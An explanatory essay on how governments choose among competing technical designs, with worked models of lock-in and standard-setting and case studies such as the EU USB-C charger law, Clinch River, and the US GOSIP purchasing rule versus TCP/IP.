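# How Governments Choose Among Rival Technical Designs, and How Those Choices Have Turned Out

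## How a government comes to select one technical variant

Governments sometimes decide which of several competing technical designs a whole society will use. Since 28 December 2024, new phones, tablets and headphones that charge by cable have needed a USB-C port to be sold in the European Union. In the 1950s the US Navy chose the light-water reactor for its submarines, and that design came to dominate civilian nuclear power. In the mid-1970s the US Air Force chose McDonnell Douglas over Boeing for an order of about sixty tanker and cargo aircraft. According to Cabral and Kretschmer's *Standards battles and public policy*, the order kept McDonnell Douglas's DC-10 airliner programme alive for a while longer.

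A variant is one of several technical designs that could serve the same purpose. In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, the economist W. Brian Arthur (1983) used the word more narrowly, for a version of a single technology. Steam, electricity and petrol were rival technologies for driving a car in the 1890s, and by 1904 there were dozens of variants of the steam car. Governments choose between technologies as well as between versions of one technology, so the wider sense, which also counts steam and petrol cars as variants, is more useful.

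A government can choose a technical variant without choosing a firm. The European rule on USB-C ports favours no manufacturer, because any of them may build one. The Air Force, however, bought an aircraft design that only one company made, so it also chose a supplier. A government can hardly select a proprietary design without enriching its owner. General research funding leaves the choice of variant to later users, as when a ministry pays for work on batteries of every chemistry. A ministry that pays only for work on lithium cells has begun to make that choice itself.

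### Routes and reasons

The most direct route is a design mandate, a rule that specifies which technology firms must use. The European charger law, for example, requires the USB-C socket and, for devices that draw more than 15 watts, a particular charging protocol. A performance standard instead sets a measurable result and lets firms choose how to achieve it. For chargers, it might require that any charger fill any phone's battery within a given time, whatever the shape of the plug. If only one available variant can meet the standard, it becomes a de facto mandate for that variant. Exhaust limits came close to doing this for the catalytic converter.

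A government can require permit holders to use a particular design, as European governments did when they licensed mobile phone operators on condition that they use the GSM standard. A regulator can also publish a list of approved products and bar the rest, which is roughly how the US Environmental Protection Agency regulates chemical substitutes for ozone-depleting CFCs.

A government can favor one variant through subsidies or purchases without banning the others. A subsidy makes the variant cheaper for everybody, as Japan's did for its high-definition television system. A government that is a large customer can shift a market through its own purchases. By 2002, according to Cabral and Kretschmer, the US Department of Defense, several German government offices and China's Post Office had all adopted Linux, a free rival to Microsoft's Windows. Such buyers may want to preserve competition,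 or only to avoid depending on one vendor. Purchases can also select a variant by accident, as when the Navy's purchases of submarine engines influenced which design power stations used, although the Navy had no need to settle that question.

Governments usually give one of three reasons for intervening. One is compatibility, because people gain when their equipment works with other people's, and rival firms may never agree on a common design. Another is harm to third parties. The buyer of a car does not pay for the smog it causes, so has little reason to look for a cleaner engine. The third is to build a national industry around a design, as several states sought to do with computers. Prestige can also matter. Puffert's *Path Dependence*, a survey of the economic history, relates Robin Cowan's argument that light-water reactors were rushed into civilian use because, during the Cold War,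 displaying peaceful nuclear technology was worth more politically than searching for the most efficient design.

Governments often have several reasons for selecting a design. The European Commission's *EU common charger rules* (2024) cited convenience, a saving to consumers of about €250 million a year on unnecessary chargers, and the 11,000 tonnes of waste that discarded and unused chargers create annually. The selected design may only partly achieve its aims. The European Commission's *Market developments, market fragmentation and technological progress of wired charging* (2026) cited a study in which over 60% of device owners had experienced trouble at least once when using a charger other than the one supplied. Some products have the right socket but do not follow the full USB specification. A design that suits phones also does not suit every device. Makers of electric toothbrushes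 reported that USB-C sockets kept failing their safety tests because water can short the closely spaced pins, and the Commission judged the rules unsuitable for toothbrushes.

### Network effects and lock-in

These selections can last for decades because later users tend to follow earlier ones. A network effect exists when a product becomes more valuable to each user as more people use compatible ones. Klemperer (2005), in *Network Effects and Switching Costs*, separates direct effects from indirect ones. Telephones have a direct effect because each new subscriber is one more person to call. The effect for computers is largely indirect, since a machine with more owners attracts more software, which benefits every owner. Experience can also favor an established design without a network effect, because engineers learn from each reactor or aircraft in service and make the next one better or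 cheaper.

The result may be lock-in, in which switching to another variant costs more than any single user or firm will bear. The economic historian Paul David made the QWERTY keyboard the standard example in 1985. Guinnane and Wright (2023), in *Paul A. David*, a memoir of his work, list three things he thought held it in place: keyboards had to match the layout typists had learned, the whole system of machines and training became cheaper as it spread, and typists could not transfer their investment in learning one layout to another.

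Arthur's model shows how lock-in builds up one buyer at a time. Two variants, A and B, compete for people who arrive one after another in random order, half of them inclined to A and half to B. Each person looks at how many others have already adopted each variant, takes whichever is worth more at that moment, and keeps it. Let nA and nB be the numbers of users so far. For someone who prefers A, the two options are worth:

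- variant A: a + r·nA
- variant B: b + r·nB

Here a and b are the values of the two variants on their own, with a larger than b, and r is the value that each earlier user adds. This person defects to B when b + r·nB is greater than a + r·nA, which rearranges to

nB − nA > (a − b)/r.

Suppose a = 10, b = 6 and r = 0.5. The threshold is (10 − 6)/0.5 = 8, so people who prefer A give it up once B leads by more than 8 users.

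| Users of A | Users of B | Value of A | Value of B | Choice of someone who prefers A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 6 | A |
| 10 | 14 | 15 | 13 | A |
| 10 | 18 | 15 | 15 | indifferent |
| 10 | 20 | 15 | 16 | B |
| 100 | 110 | 60 | 61 | B |

The gap in numbers matters, not the market share. In the last row, a lead of 110 to 100 is enough.

Suppose the people who prefer B are the mirror image, with 10 for B and 6 for A, and anyone who is exactly indifferent follows their own taste. While neither variant leads by more than 8 adopters, everyone chooses by taste, and the lead rises and falls at random, like the score in a coin-tossing game. Once either variant leads by 9, both groups choose it, so its lead keeps growing. Arthur showed that one variant is certain to reach that lead eventually. With these numbers, it takes 81 adopters on average. Since the two variants are equally good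 overall, the order in which people arrive decides the winner.

A weaker network effect makes this slower. If r is 0.05, the threshold rises to 80 users, and if r is zero, no lead is large enough to change anyone's choice. Arthur noted that some markets never tip. Hydroelectric power becomes more expensive as good dam sites run out, which leaves room for other sources. Two cotton-spinning machines, the ring and the mule, shared the market until the 1920s because they suited different grades of cotton.

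### Why an early push counts for more

If a government in this example buys three units of A before anyone else has chosen, A's chance of winning rises from one half to two thirds. If it instead waits until B has a lead of 9 and another 100 people have also chosen B, B leads by 109. Buying three units of A then achieves nothing, because the government would need to buy 101 to cut the lead to 8 and reopen the contest. A modest subsidy would also fail. To win over even a person who prefers A, it would have to exceed 50.5, about five times what A is worth on its own, and that figure grows with every further sale of B.

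Arthur concluded that small subsidies do not revive a variant that the market has excluded, while large ones shift the whole market to it and drive the other variant out. A government with a clear favourite therefore does best to support it from the outset. *Lock-in & Break-out from Technological Trajectories* (Dolfsma and Leydesdorff, 2009) starts from the same inequality and advises a government that wants to keep two rivals alive to intervene early too, for instance by buying the one that seems to be losing. But early on, when intervention is cheap, a government also knows least about which variant deserves support.

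The model assumes that nobody owns A or B and that nobody looks ahead. Liebowitz and Margolis objected to both assumptions in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*. They argued that the owner of a design with better long-run prospects could sell it below cost to early buyers and recover the money later, so the better design would win after all. Puffert replies that with a new technology, neither sellers nor buyers can usually foresee much. The objection seems strongest where a variant has a rich and confident owner, and it is weak for open designs that nobody sells or designs whose merits nobody has yet measured.

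Laws and property rights can also hold a technology in place, which Arthur's equations do not capture. Unruh (2000), in *Understanding carbon lock-in*, argued that fossil-fuel energy persists because the technology and the institutions that govern it developed together. In a smaller case, Britain's railways hauled coal in tiny, antiquated wagons until the middle of the twentieth century. Puffert reports an estimate by the historian Peter Scott that large modern wagons under railway control would have cut operating costs by about 56%. But collieries owned many of the old wagons, and regulation obliged the railways either to carry them or to pay heavy compensation. Most of the savings would also have come only after a large share of the old wagons had gone. Replacement had to wait until the state nationalised both industries after the Second World War. Another historian, Van Vleck, found much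 smaller gains from scrapping the wagons, largely because she assumed that ownership and regulation would not change.

### Judging a past choice

Anyone who calls a past selection a success or a failure is comparing it with something that never happened. Frontier Economics' *Counterfactuals for Research and Innovation Evaluation* (2024), a review for Britain's public research funder, explains that evaluators have to measure a policy against what would have happened without it, which they can only estimate. Judgements of the light-water reactor depend heavily on this estimate. Cabral and Kretschmer cite Cowan for the view that it is an inferior design. Puffert gives a more guarded version of Cowan's argument, that other designs might have proved superior had they received as much development. I think this is closer to what anyone could establish. The other designs did not receive as much development,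 so comparing them with the light-water reactor rests on engineering judgement.

Whether a selection turned out well also depends on the period examined and whose gains and losses count. Europe's early commitment to GSM looked better in the first years, when mobile phones spread faster there than in the United States, than after the gap closed. The British wagon rules protected colliery owners at the railways' expense. Anyone judging a selection therefore has to state the dates covered and whether the gains and losses counted are those of users, taxpayers, domestic manufacturers or the people who breathe the exhaust.

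Whether a choice was sensible at the time is a separate question from how it turned out. Liebowitz and Margolis sort lasting choices by what people knew when they made them. Some choices do no harm, and others prove worse than an alternative only in the light of later knowledge. In third-degree path dependence, people knew of a better option and had a feasible way to reach it, but did not take it. They devised the scheme for markets and doubted that third-degree cases were common, but it applies just as well to ministries. A minister who ignores available test results has decided badly even if the chosen design succeeds, while one who follows the best available evidence and backs a losing design has been unlucky.

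Famous cases also make a poor sample. Writers return to the spectacular ones, while selections that worked quietly, or that a government dropped after a year, leave little to study. Repetition can also make a doubtful story seem established. David cited a claim that typists who retrained on the rival Dvorak keyboard recovered the cost within ten days. Liebowitz and Margolis showed that the experiments behind such claims were dubious, and pointed to ergonomic studies that found an advantage of 2 to 6% for Dvorak. Puffert cites the ergonomics expert Donald Norman for a figure of about 10%.

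Even summaries of the same research can disagree. Cabral and Kretschmer present Cowan and Philip Gunby's study of pest control as a success for temporary public support: the US Department of Agriculture sponsored integrated pest management, which relies partly on predatory insects, and farmers became locked in to it. Puffert takes the same study to show that the method often failed to spread, because pesticide drifting from neighbouring fields made it unworkable unless all nearby farmers switched together. Counting well-known successes and failures therefore can't show how often governments choose well, though a detailed account of a single case can still show why that choice went right or wrong.

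## Whether the state should choose: the case against picking winners

Picking winners means backing a particular firm or technology in the belief that it will succeed. Many economists think governments should not do this. They argue that officials lack the knowledge to choose well and face few consequences for mistakes, that firms with a stake in the choice steer it, and that a failing programme is hard to stop.

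### Knowledge and incentives

The knowledge argument goes back to Friedrich Hayek's *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). Much of what matters in an economy, Hayek wrote, is knowledge of particular circumstances, such as which machine is standing idle or which ship is sailing half empty. Nobody has all of it, and officials cannot collect it as statistics, because statistics lump together items that differ in location or quality. Prices let people respond to changes without knowing their causes. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises and users economise, whether a mine has closed or somebody has found a new use for the metal.

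Lewin (2001), in *The Market Process and the Economics of QWERTY*, points out that typewriter keyboards are unusually easy to compare, because speed and accuracy are nearly all that matter. Videocassette buyers cared about picture quality, playing time, cassette size and durability, and only their purchases showed how they weighed these against each other. A ministry choosing a cassette format from laboratory tests would have had to guess how much each feature mattered to buyers.

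Hayek conceded that where the relevant knowledge is scientific, a body of well-chosen experts may be best placed to hold it, although somebody must then choose the experts. His argument is therefore much weaker against a decision that depends on how toxic a chemical is than against one that depends on what users will want in ten years. His followers apply it even to modest tariffs and subsidies. According to Cafe Hayek's *Bonus Quotation of the Day* (2021), anyone who proposes them must explain "how the market-intervening authority will acquire this knowledge of time, place, and circumstance".

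Officials also have weaker incentives than investors to choose well. An investor who backs a bad design loses money, whereas an official who does so usually keeps their salary and pension while taxpayers or users bear the loss. Officials do fear visible failures, but that fear can also distort their choices. The Cato Institute's *R&D Boondoggle*, a libertarian critique of joint government-industry research programmes, notes that opponents treat any failed project as proof that the whole programme has failed. Managers therefore favour the safest proposals, which are often the ones that firms would have paid for anyway.

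### Capture and persistence

Firms that stand to gain from a choice will try to influence it. During the Senate's 1983 debates on industrial policy, Democratic senator William Proxmire predicted that "money will go where the political power is". FEE, a free-market foundation, quotes him to support what it calls an iron law of politics.

Interested parties can also shape the evidence. The claim that retraining on the Dvorak keyboard quickly paid for itself came from wartime trials by the US Navy. Lewin relates that Liebowitz and Margolis suspected August Dvorak of helping to run those trials. He was the Navy's leading expert on time-and-motion studies, and he owned the patent. In 1956 Earle Strong ran an apparently more careful experiment for the General Services Administration, the US government's purchasing agency, and concluded that retraining would never pay for itself. A government that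 re-equipped its offices because of the Navy's report would probably have wasted its money.

Once a chosen variant supports jobs and profits, the people whose income depends on it defend it politically, as they do with American corn ethanol. *The Technology Pork Barrel* (Cohen, Noll and Banks, 1991) is the best-known study of how such support keeps failing projects alive. "Pork barrel" refers to public spending that legislators steer to their own districts.

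### Six American programmes

The book examined six federal programmes meant to produce commercially useful technology: a supersonic airliner, communications satellites, the space shuttle, a breeder reactor, synthetic fuels from coal, and photovoltaic (solar) cells. Linda Cohen told Anne Michaud of the *Los Angeles Times* that the satellites had paid off handsomely and that photovoltaics were a technical success, though there was no large solar industry in 1991. The growth of solar power since then has strengthened her verdict on photovoltaics.

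Cohen called the other four programmes failures because the government did not change course once it had their results, not because they had failed commercially. She argued that money spent on a research programme buys information about whether something will work, and that a disappointing answer can be worth the price.

The breeder reactor, which makes more nuclear fuel than it uses, shows the pattern best. In the 1960s planners expected electricity demand to grow fast, uranium to be scarce and the light-water reactor industry to boom, so they thought the country would need breeders by 1990. By 1975 all three assumptions had proved wrong. The government still spent another eight years trying to build a demonstration plant at Clinch River, Tennessee, while cost estimates kept rising. To pay for it, officials cut small-scale breeder research that might have been useful later. Cohen saw the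 same pattern in the space shuttle programme, where cost overruns took money from space science.

The government's own studies estimated that the synthetic fuels programme's costs exceeded its benefits by billions of dollars. The Cato Institute's *New Technology Policy United States* puts the waste at $3 billion and quotes Cohen and Noll's judgement that the programme "had a quality of madness to it".

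Cohen and Noll gave a political explanation for the timing, which The American Prospect summarises. Before a programme starts, its jobs are hypothetical, so legislators focus mainly on costs and benefits. Once contractors have hired people, cancellation destroys real jobs in known districts. Economic scrutiny therefore weakens as the evidence improves. Cohen and Noll's data on congressional votes also suggested that project size matters. Small projects brought too little to a district to sway its member, and very large ones attracted so much attention that party and ideology counted for more. That would make medium-sized projects the most vulnerable to pressure to protect local jobs, but Clinch River was very large and still took eight years to cancel.

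Hart (2017), in *Across the "Second Valley of Death"*, tested the thesis again on 53 American energy demonstration projects begun between 2009 and 2011. The Department of Energy was more willing to end poorly performing projects than its record from the 1970s suggests. One reason may be that the 2009 stimulus law that paid for the projects set a completion deadline and spared them annual votes on funding. Hart still thought that large projects could outlive their usefulness, and found that the department had scaled up some unproven technologies too quickly. But governments cannot easily leave such projects to firms. Nemet, Zipperer and Kraus (2018), in *The valley of death, the technology pork barrel, and public support*, describe a dilemma in which private investors have too little reason to fund large demonstrations and governments have a poor record of running them.

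### Judging the whole portfolio

Defenders of public support reply that critics judge it by individual failures. *The New Economics of Industrial Policy* (Juhász, Lane and Rodrik, 2024) compares two companies that the Department of Energy backed with similar loan guarantees. The solar cell maker Solyndra collapsed, while Tesla, which might have failed without the guarantee, became a very large company. Four ventures of the public-private Fundación Chile, including one in salmon farming, reportedly earned enough to pay for all its others.

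Suppose a government funds ten projects at $100 million each. Seven produce nothing, two return $150 million each and one returns $1.2 billion. The portfolio costs $1 billion and returns $1.5 billion, so it gains $500 million even though most of the projects fail. How much it gains depends on when officials stop the failures:

| Spending on each of the seven failures | Total cost | Total return | Net result |
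|---|---|---|---|
| $40 million, stopped early | $580 million | $1,500 million | +$920 million |
| $100 million, as planned | $1,000 million | $1,500 million | +$500 million |
| $200 million, kept alive | $1,700 million | $1,500 million | −$200 million |

An overrun of about $71 million on each failure is enough to wipe out the gain. The portfolio reply therefore answers the knowledge argument well, since officials need not know in advance which project will succeed, but it does not answer the persistence argument. Juhász and colleagues accept this. They judge a government by whether it can stop supporting losers, and they note that Solyndra kept its backing long after it stopped being viable. They recommend clear benchmarks, close monitoring and explicit procedures for reversing course.

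Ending support too soon is also a mistake. The World Bank's *Industrial Policy for Development* warns that automatic end dates can cut off support before firms have had time to learn. It recommends extending support only where there is demonstrated improvement. This advice is sensible, but it returns to officials some of the discretion that a fixed deadline removes.

Private investors also make decisions with poor information. Borrus and Stowsky (1997), in *Technology Policy and Economic Growth*, point out that General Electric and Westinghouse both failed in mainframe computers while IBM succeeded. They see no evidence that private investors are better than governments at picking winners in advance. They also cite a review in which firms typically earned returns of 20 to 30% on their own research, while the average return to society was about 50%. A public portfolio can therefore be worthwhile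 even if a private fund would lose money on it.

Arthur showed with his model of lock-in that buyers can also commit early to a design. According to Lewin, however, Liebowitz and Margolis found insufficient evidence that an inferior product won in videocassettes or when Windows beat the Macintosh. But even if such errors are common, officials might make just as many, and they would be slower to correct them. Borrus and Stowsky themselves observe that private losers leave the market.

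### What recent studies have measured

Most of the statistical evidence concerns industrial policy, in which a government tries to shift an economy towards chosen industries or activities. Older studies found that heavily subsidised industries performed worse, and many economists concluded that subsidies failed. Juhász and colleagues show that the same pattern can appear when subsidies work. Suppose market failures hold one industry to 80% of its potential and another to 40%. A capable government gives the weaker industry the larger subsidy, and the two rise to, say, 82% and 58% after allowing for the cost. The more heavily subsidised industry still performs worse, although it gained more. A government that merely rewarded its friends could produce the same pattern, so the pattern alone can't show whether subsidies worked.

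Newer studies examine cases where governments gave support for reasons unrelated to an industry's prospects. In a British case described by Juhász and colleagues, European Union rules determined which depressed areas could receive investment subsidies. The subsidies created jobs, but only in small firms, and did not raise productivity. A similar Italian scheme increased employment by 17% over six years. South Korea promoted heavy industry in the 1970s because its leaders feared for the country's military security. The favoured sectors expanded and became more productive, and so did industries that bought from them. But another survey, *New Industrial Policy*, describes the Korean record as more ambiguous when unintended consequences are included.

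The case closest to a choice of technology is American research during the Second World War, when the government selected radar and mass-produced penicillin for support. The spending influenced where Americans invented things for decades afterwards, but all of this long-run effect came from the 5% of research clusters that had been the most inventive in 1930. Officials seem to have done well by adding to existing strength rather than by spotting potential that nobody else had seen.

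Studies from 2025 and 2026, many of them by economists at the International Monetary Fund, are less favourable to industrial policy. *Do Industrial Policies Increase Trade Competitiveness?* (Huang, Baquie and colleagues, 2025) used a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in targeted products with the change in others, and found that results varied by product and policy instrument. *Industrial Policies and Firm Performance* (Machado Parente, Baquie and colleagues, 2025) found that subsidies favouring domestic firms raised output and productivity at first, but that the gains faded or reversed in the medium term. *Shaping Innovation* (2026), a draft by Baquié, Huang and colleagues, found that protectionist policies had no effect on domestic patent applications within four years.

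In *Industrial Policy Is Adapting to Crises, but Remains Hard to Implement Effectively*, Jakubik, Jaumotte and colleagues (2026) find that better institutions and regulation can raise output in inefficient industries by as much as 10% in the medium term, five times the increase that follows industrial policy. However, the effects of industrial policy were up to four times larger in sectors with severe market distortions, and support for green technology produced more durable gains. In *Industrial Policy for Development*, the full text of the World Bank study, Fernandes and Reed (2026) report an average gain of only 1% of GDP even under ideal conditions. In 1993 the Bank advised most developing countries against industrial policy. It now thinks every country should consider it, but finds that governments too often choose blunt tools such as broad tariffs.

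A company can also gain from a subsidy without becoming better at what it does. The OECD's *The Market Implications of Industrial Subsidies* (2025) used confidential data on the largest manufacturers in 14 industries. Subsidies raised their shares of world markets but had no effect, or a negative one, on investment and productivity. The paper suggests that recipients may have undercut competitors or scared them off investing. But VoxChina's *Do Industrial Policies Improve Efficiency?* describes a study which found that China's preferential credit between 2009 and 2020 could raise productivity across the economy by moving capital to better uses.

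Together, these studies make it hard to defend the blanket claim that industrial policy never works, and harder still to defend large promises about what it can do. Nearly all of them measure the effects of helping an industry or a firm, so they provide little evidence about choosing among rival designs. They also cannot settle the argument about capture because, as Juhász and colleagues admit, a study of subsidies distributed almost at random cannot show how well politicians would direct them.

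### Backing several variants or imposing one

The portfolio reply fails when a government imposes one variant on everyone. In the example above, officials could fund all ten projects and see which succeeded. If they had to impose one, with no way to predict which would succeed, they would have a seven in ten chance of choosing one that produced nothing.

A government that picks the wrong design might also never learn of its mistake. While rival designs are on sale, people can compare their costs and breakdowns, and engineers keep improving them. A mandate ends those sales, as does a subsidy large enough to drive the rivals out. Users may still complain about the chosen design, but nobody can show them what a competitor would have achieved by then. Hayek's *Competition as a Discovery Procedure* (2002), a translation of a 1968 lecture, describes competition as a way of discovering facts that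 would otherwise "remain unknown".

This objection is weaker if another country keeps using the rejected designs, because people can still compare the results, as Europeans and Americans could with their mobile phone systems. Competition also reveals only the qualities buyers pay for, so car sales alone will not reveal the cleanest engine. A performance standard can require low emissions without prescribing a design, although some critics think such neutral rules favour incumbents.

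An official can check how far the case against picking winners applies to a particular decision by asking:

- **Can experts measure what matters?** They can test a chemical's toxicity. They can only guess what users will want from a product that does not yet exist.
- **Do buyers already pay for the harm or benefit at issue?** If they do, their choices carry information that the ministry lacks. If they do not, leaving the choice to the market will not protect anyone else.
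- **Who produced the evidence?** A trial run by the owner of the patent needs repeating by somebody with nothing to gain.
- **What result would end the support, by what date, and who can end it?** Legislators with contractors in their districts are poorly placed to do so. The best time to settle this is before anyone has been hired.
- **Will anybody still be using a rival if the choice turns out to be wrong?** A government that funds several variants can usually answer yes. One that imposes a single variant usually cannot, and it needs a reason for uniformity strong enough to justify losing the comparison, such as users' need for equipment that works together.

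## Why a shared network standard is a different kind of choice

Telephones, computer networks and chargers can give a government a reason to choose a single design. A network standard is a set of technical specifications that lets products from different makers work together. Much of its value comes from network effects, which means that it becomes more useful as more people adopt it. A country can run two designs of power station side by side because both supply electricity to the same appliances, but if it has two telephone systems that cannot connect, people on one cannot call people on the other. An adequate standard that everybody uses can therefore be worth more than two excellent ones that divide the users.

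### A game with two firms

Suppose Firm 1 has developed variant A, Firm 2 has developed variant B, and each must decide which to build. The first number in each cell is Firm 1's profit and the second is Firm 2's.

| | Firm 2 builds A | Firm 2 builds B |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1 builds A** | 6, 4 | 3, 3 |
| **Firm 1 builds B** | 3, 3 | 4, 6 |

*Compatibility, Standardization, and Network Effects* (Gandal, 2002) describes a model of this kind used by the economists Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner. Agreement on either variant yields 10 in total and a mismatch yields 6, so agreement adds 4 to the total. Each firm would rather give way and get 4 than stand alone and get 3, but it would like the other to give way first.

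If neither firm knows what the other will do, each may build its own variant. Let p be the probability that Firm 1 builds A. Firm 2 then expects 4p + 3(1 − p) from building A and 3p + 6(1 − p) from building B. These are equal when p = 3/4. By symmetry, when each firm's odds leave the other expecting the same from A and B, each builds its own variant three times in four. They build the same variant only 3/8 of the time, and their expected total is 3/8 × 10 + 5/8 × 6 = 7.5.

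A mandate for either variant raises the total to 10. The firm whose preferred variant is not chosen earns 4, which is still more than the 3.75 it could expect from guessing. Even if the government picked a clumsy design that cut the total from 10 to 8, the firms would together earn more than they could expect from guessing.

Such a mandate is also partly self-enforcing, because once Firm 2 expects Firm 1 to build A, Firm 2 earns more by building A too. An exhaust limit is different, because a car maker can save money by cheating no matter how many of its competitors comply.

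### When a gateway will do

A gateway is a converter or interconnection rule that lets incompatible systems work together. Suppose a free one raises the mismatch payoffs from (3, 3) to (5, 5), so that the total is 10 in every cell. Whatever the other firm builds, Firm 1 does better with A and Firm 2 does better with B, so they build different variants and earn 5 each. A mandate would move one unit of profit from one firm to the other without raising the total, and it would end the competition between the designs.

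If the gateway costs each firm 0.5, a mandate is worth 1 in total, so the cost of conversion matters a great deal. Rosero Abad, Bekkers and Raiteri, in *Open standards, closed standards or vertical integration?*, leave converters out of their comparison because earlier work found them costly and inefficient. Baird (2007), in *The Government at the Standards Bazaar*, calls them commonplace in software and electronics. Baird wrote the article while consulting for Microsoft, which had an interest in the matter because Massachusetts had by then chosen open formats for its state documents. The two views may fit different technologies. A program that translates files costs almost nothing to copy, but where two railway gauges meet, workers have to move every crate from one train to another.

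### Conditions for a useful mandate

A mandate therefore helps most when compatibility brings large gains, no cheap gateway exists, and the variants are of similar quality. If agreement on A were worth 16 and agreement on B only 10, a government that imposed B would give up 6 to gain 4. Quality includes whether anyone can yet buy a working product.

Finally, many suppliers must be free to build to the standard, and patents can prevent this. Suppose Firm 1 holds a patent that anyone building A must license. Without a mandate, it can charge Firm 2 a royalty of at most 1, because at any higher price Firm 2 would earn more by building B alone. If the government makes A compulsory, Firm 2's only alternative is to leave the market, so the royalty can rise to nearly 4. The higher royalty gives Firm 1 good reason to spend money lobbying for the mandate. South Korea ran into this problem when it chose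 CDMA, a mobile phone system on which the American company Qualcomm held key patents.

The usual remedy is a promise to license patents on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. As Rosero Abad and colleagues explain, the World Trade Organization's principles for international standards do not cover patent licensing, while the European Commission asks for such terms. But a promise of "reasonable" terms does not specify a royalty. A government has the most bargaining power while it can still choose a rival design, so that is the best time to get a maximum royalty in writing.

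### Committees and market contests

Governments can also leave the choice to a contest or to an industry committee. In a contest, firms cut prices to win early buyers and keep improving their designs, but people who buy the losing design are left with equipment that nobody supports. Fear of this can make buyers wait, which can cause every design to fail. Gandal gives the example of quadraphonic sound, which promised concert-like music at home in the early 1970s. Columbia backed one system, and JVC and RCA backed another. Consumers put off buying, and both systems had failed by the mid-1970s.

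Farrell and Saloner found that committees are more likely than markets to reach agreement but take longer. In their model, the best approach was a mixture in which firms negotiate but any of them may go ahead alone. DVD player makers and film studios agreed on one format in the 1990s to avoid another videocassette format war. A mandate can in principle be quicker than a committee or a market, but it brings back Hayek's knowledge problem.

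Rosero Abad and colleagues compared electric vehicles, game consoles, bank cards and home computers. Open standards worked best where the makers of complementary products, such as charging stations or software, had enough reason to join in. Where they didn't, a single company could start the market by supplying everything itself, and it tended to open up later. They conclude that open standards are usually better in the long run, but often need a firm commitment from a dominant company or a regulator.

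Baird recommends that governments try incentives first, then their own purchases, before compelling anyone to adopt a standard. Baird also considers it much less risky to write an industry's existing standard into law than to impose one the industry has not yet developed. The American government tried to establish OSI through its own purchases, but the standard was still unfinished.

### OSI and the American purchasing rule

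In 1977 representatives of the British computer industry proposed that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) draw up common protocols, the rules by which computers exchange data. The project became Open Systems Interconnection (OSI). Its founders wanted to open up a market dominated by IBM and the telephone monopolies, according to *OSI*, IEEE Spectrum's history of the project. *Standards, trade and competition in the emerging Global Information Infrastructure environment* (David and Steinmueller, 1996) notes that many people saw Western European support for OSI as a way to counter IBM.

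The US Defense Department had meanwhile paid for TCP/IP, the protocols on which the internet now runs, which were incompatible with OSI. But in 1985 the National Research Council advised the department to move gradually to OSI. The following year, according to History of Computer Communications, 19 government organisations began work on a common purchasing specification, the Government OSI Profile (GOSIP). From 15 August 1990, federal agencies had to specify GOSIP protocols whenever they bought networking products that did an equivalent job.

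NIST's *Government Open Systems Interconnection Profile (GOSIP)* (1991), the second version of the federal standards agency's rule, lists its aims as making computers from different manufacturers work together, getting more suppliers to compete for government orders, and stimulating the development of OSI products. There were still too few of these products, and NIST could write only that they "are or soon will be available from major vendors".

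The choice was defensible when officials made it. The internet was still a research network, and its managers did not allow commercial traffic on its subsidised backbone until 1992. According to IEEE Spectrum, OSI was the only real option in the 1980s for a business that wanted to link different makes of computer. Internet engineers, including Vint Cerf, one of the two designers of TCP/IP, planned for OSI too. *Explaining the Role of GOSIP* (Cerf and Mills, August 1990) described how their community would help to integrate it into the internet.

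But OSI was already in trouble. In 1989 one of its own supporters, Brian Carpenter, gave a talk titled "Is OSI Too Late?" and received a standing ovation. ISO let any interested party take part, and every standard had to pass through four stages. Telephone engineers wanted computers to set up a connection before sending data, as in a phone call, while many computer scientists wanted to send each packet separately. The committees settled the dispute by including both methods, which made OSI larger and more complicated. Equipment makers had to buy paper copies of the standards from ISO, one at a time, while anyone could implement TCP/IP for free.

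TCP/IP also had more users. In *OSI*, a comment on the IEEE Spectrum article, Chiappa (2013) calls this head start a major cause of OSI's failure. *The Business of Internetworking* (2022) highlights start-ups such as Cisco and 3Com, which sold equipment to large organisations that were connecting their networks. In Arthur's model of lock-in, GOSIP would count as a late purchase of the trailing variant, and such a purchase has little effect unless it is very large.

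The rule was also weak. Agency heads could grant waivers, and agencies could buy other protocols as well. Medin (1994), in *Proposed NIST changes to FIPS 146 and 179*, points out that the rule applied only to what agencies acquired, not to what they used. An agency could therefore comply by buying OSI software and keep running TCP/IP.

The same government had imposed TCP/IP much more effectively. On 1 January 1983 ARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, stopped supporting the old protocol on its own network, the ARPANET, so its contractors had to adopt TCP/IP or lose their connection. ARPA controlled the network, had subsidised working software for popular operating systems, and set a single deadline for everyone to switch. GOSIP had none of these advantages, and it had to compete with TCP/IP, which already had many users, partly because of ARPA's decision.

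By 1994 a federal panel was reviewing the policy because the use of TCP/IP had kept growing in spite of it (Bradner, *Not Just GOSIP Anymore*, 1994). The panel concluded that no single set of protocols met all the government's needs (Federal Register, 1994). It proposed that agencies prefer open international standards first, then national and consortium standards, then widely used proprietary ones (NASA, *IETF29 FIRP Slides*). The panel counted the internet's standards among the open international ones.

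In May 1995, nearly six years after Carpenter's talk, the government removed the requirement to specify GOSIP, as NIST's *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publications (FIPS) 146-2* (1995) announced. Agencies could at least switch to TCP/IP easily, because the rule had never stopped them from buying it.

The winning protocols have proved hard to replace. In 1992 several internet leaders suggested borrowing from OSI to overcome limits on addressing and routing, and the engineers revolted. The internet community defined its own successor protocol, IPv6, in 1996, but according to IEEE Spectrum it carried only about 1% of internet traffic in 2013. ARPA had been able to set a date for everyone to switch in 1983, but no agency could do so any longer.

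### The European charger law

The European Union took a smaller risk with USB-C, because manufacturers had already developed the connector and were selling it. According to Croatia Week, the Commission proposed a law in September 2021, after voluntary industry agreements had achieved little. The Council approved it in October 2022. The rules took effect for phones and other small devices at the end of 2024 and for laptops on 28 April 2026. heise online's *Notebooks will be required to charge via USB-C* mentions exceptions for high-performance laptops. A further regulation extends the requirement to chargers, and manufacturers have until the end of 2028 to comply, according to heise online's *From 2028*.

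The case for this mandate is weaker than the case for a common telephone system. Detachable cables were already a cheap gateway, since they let one charger serve phones with different sockets. The European Commission's forecast saving on chargers works out to only about 55 cents per resident a year. But the risk is small too, because USB-C works well in most of these devices and any manufacturer may use it.

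Much of the reduction in waste depends on a separate rule that shops must offer devices without a charger. News.at's *Laptop ohne Ladegerät* (2026) reports that many retailers now sell laptops only without one. This should mean fewer unwanted chargers, but buyers who don't have a suitable charger must now choose and buy one separately.

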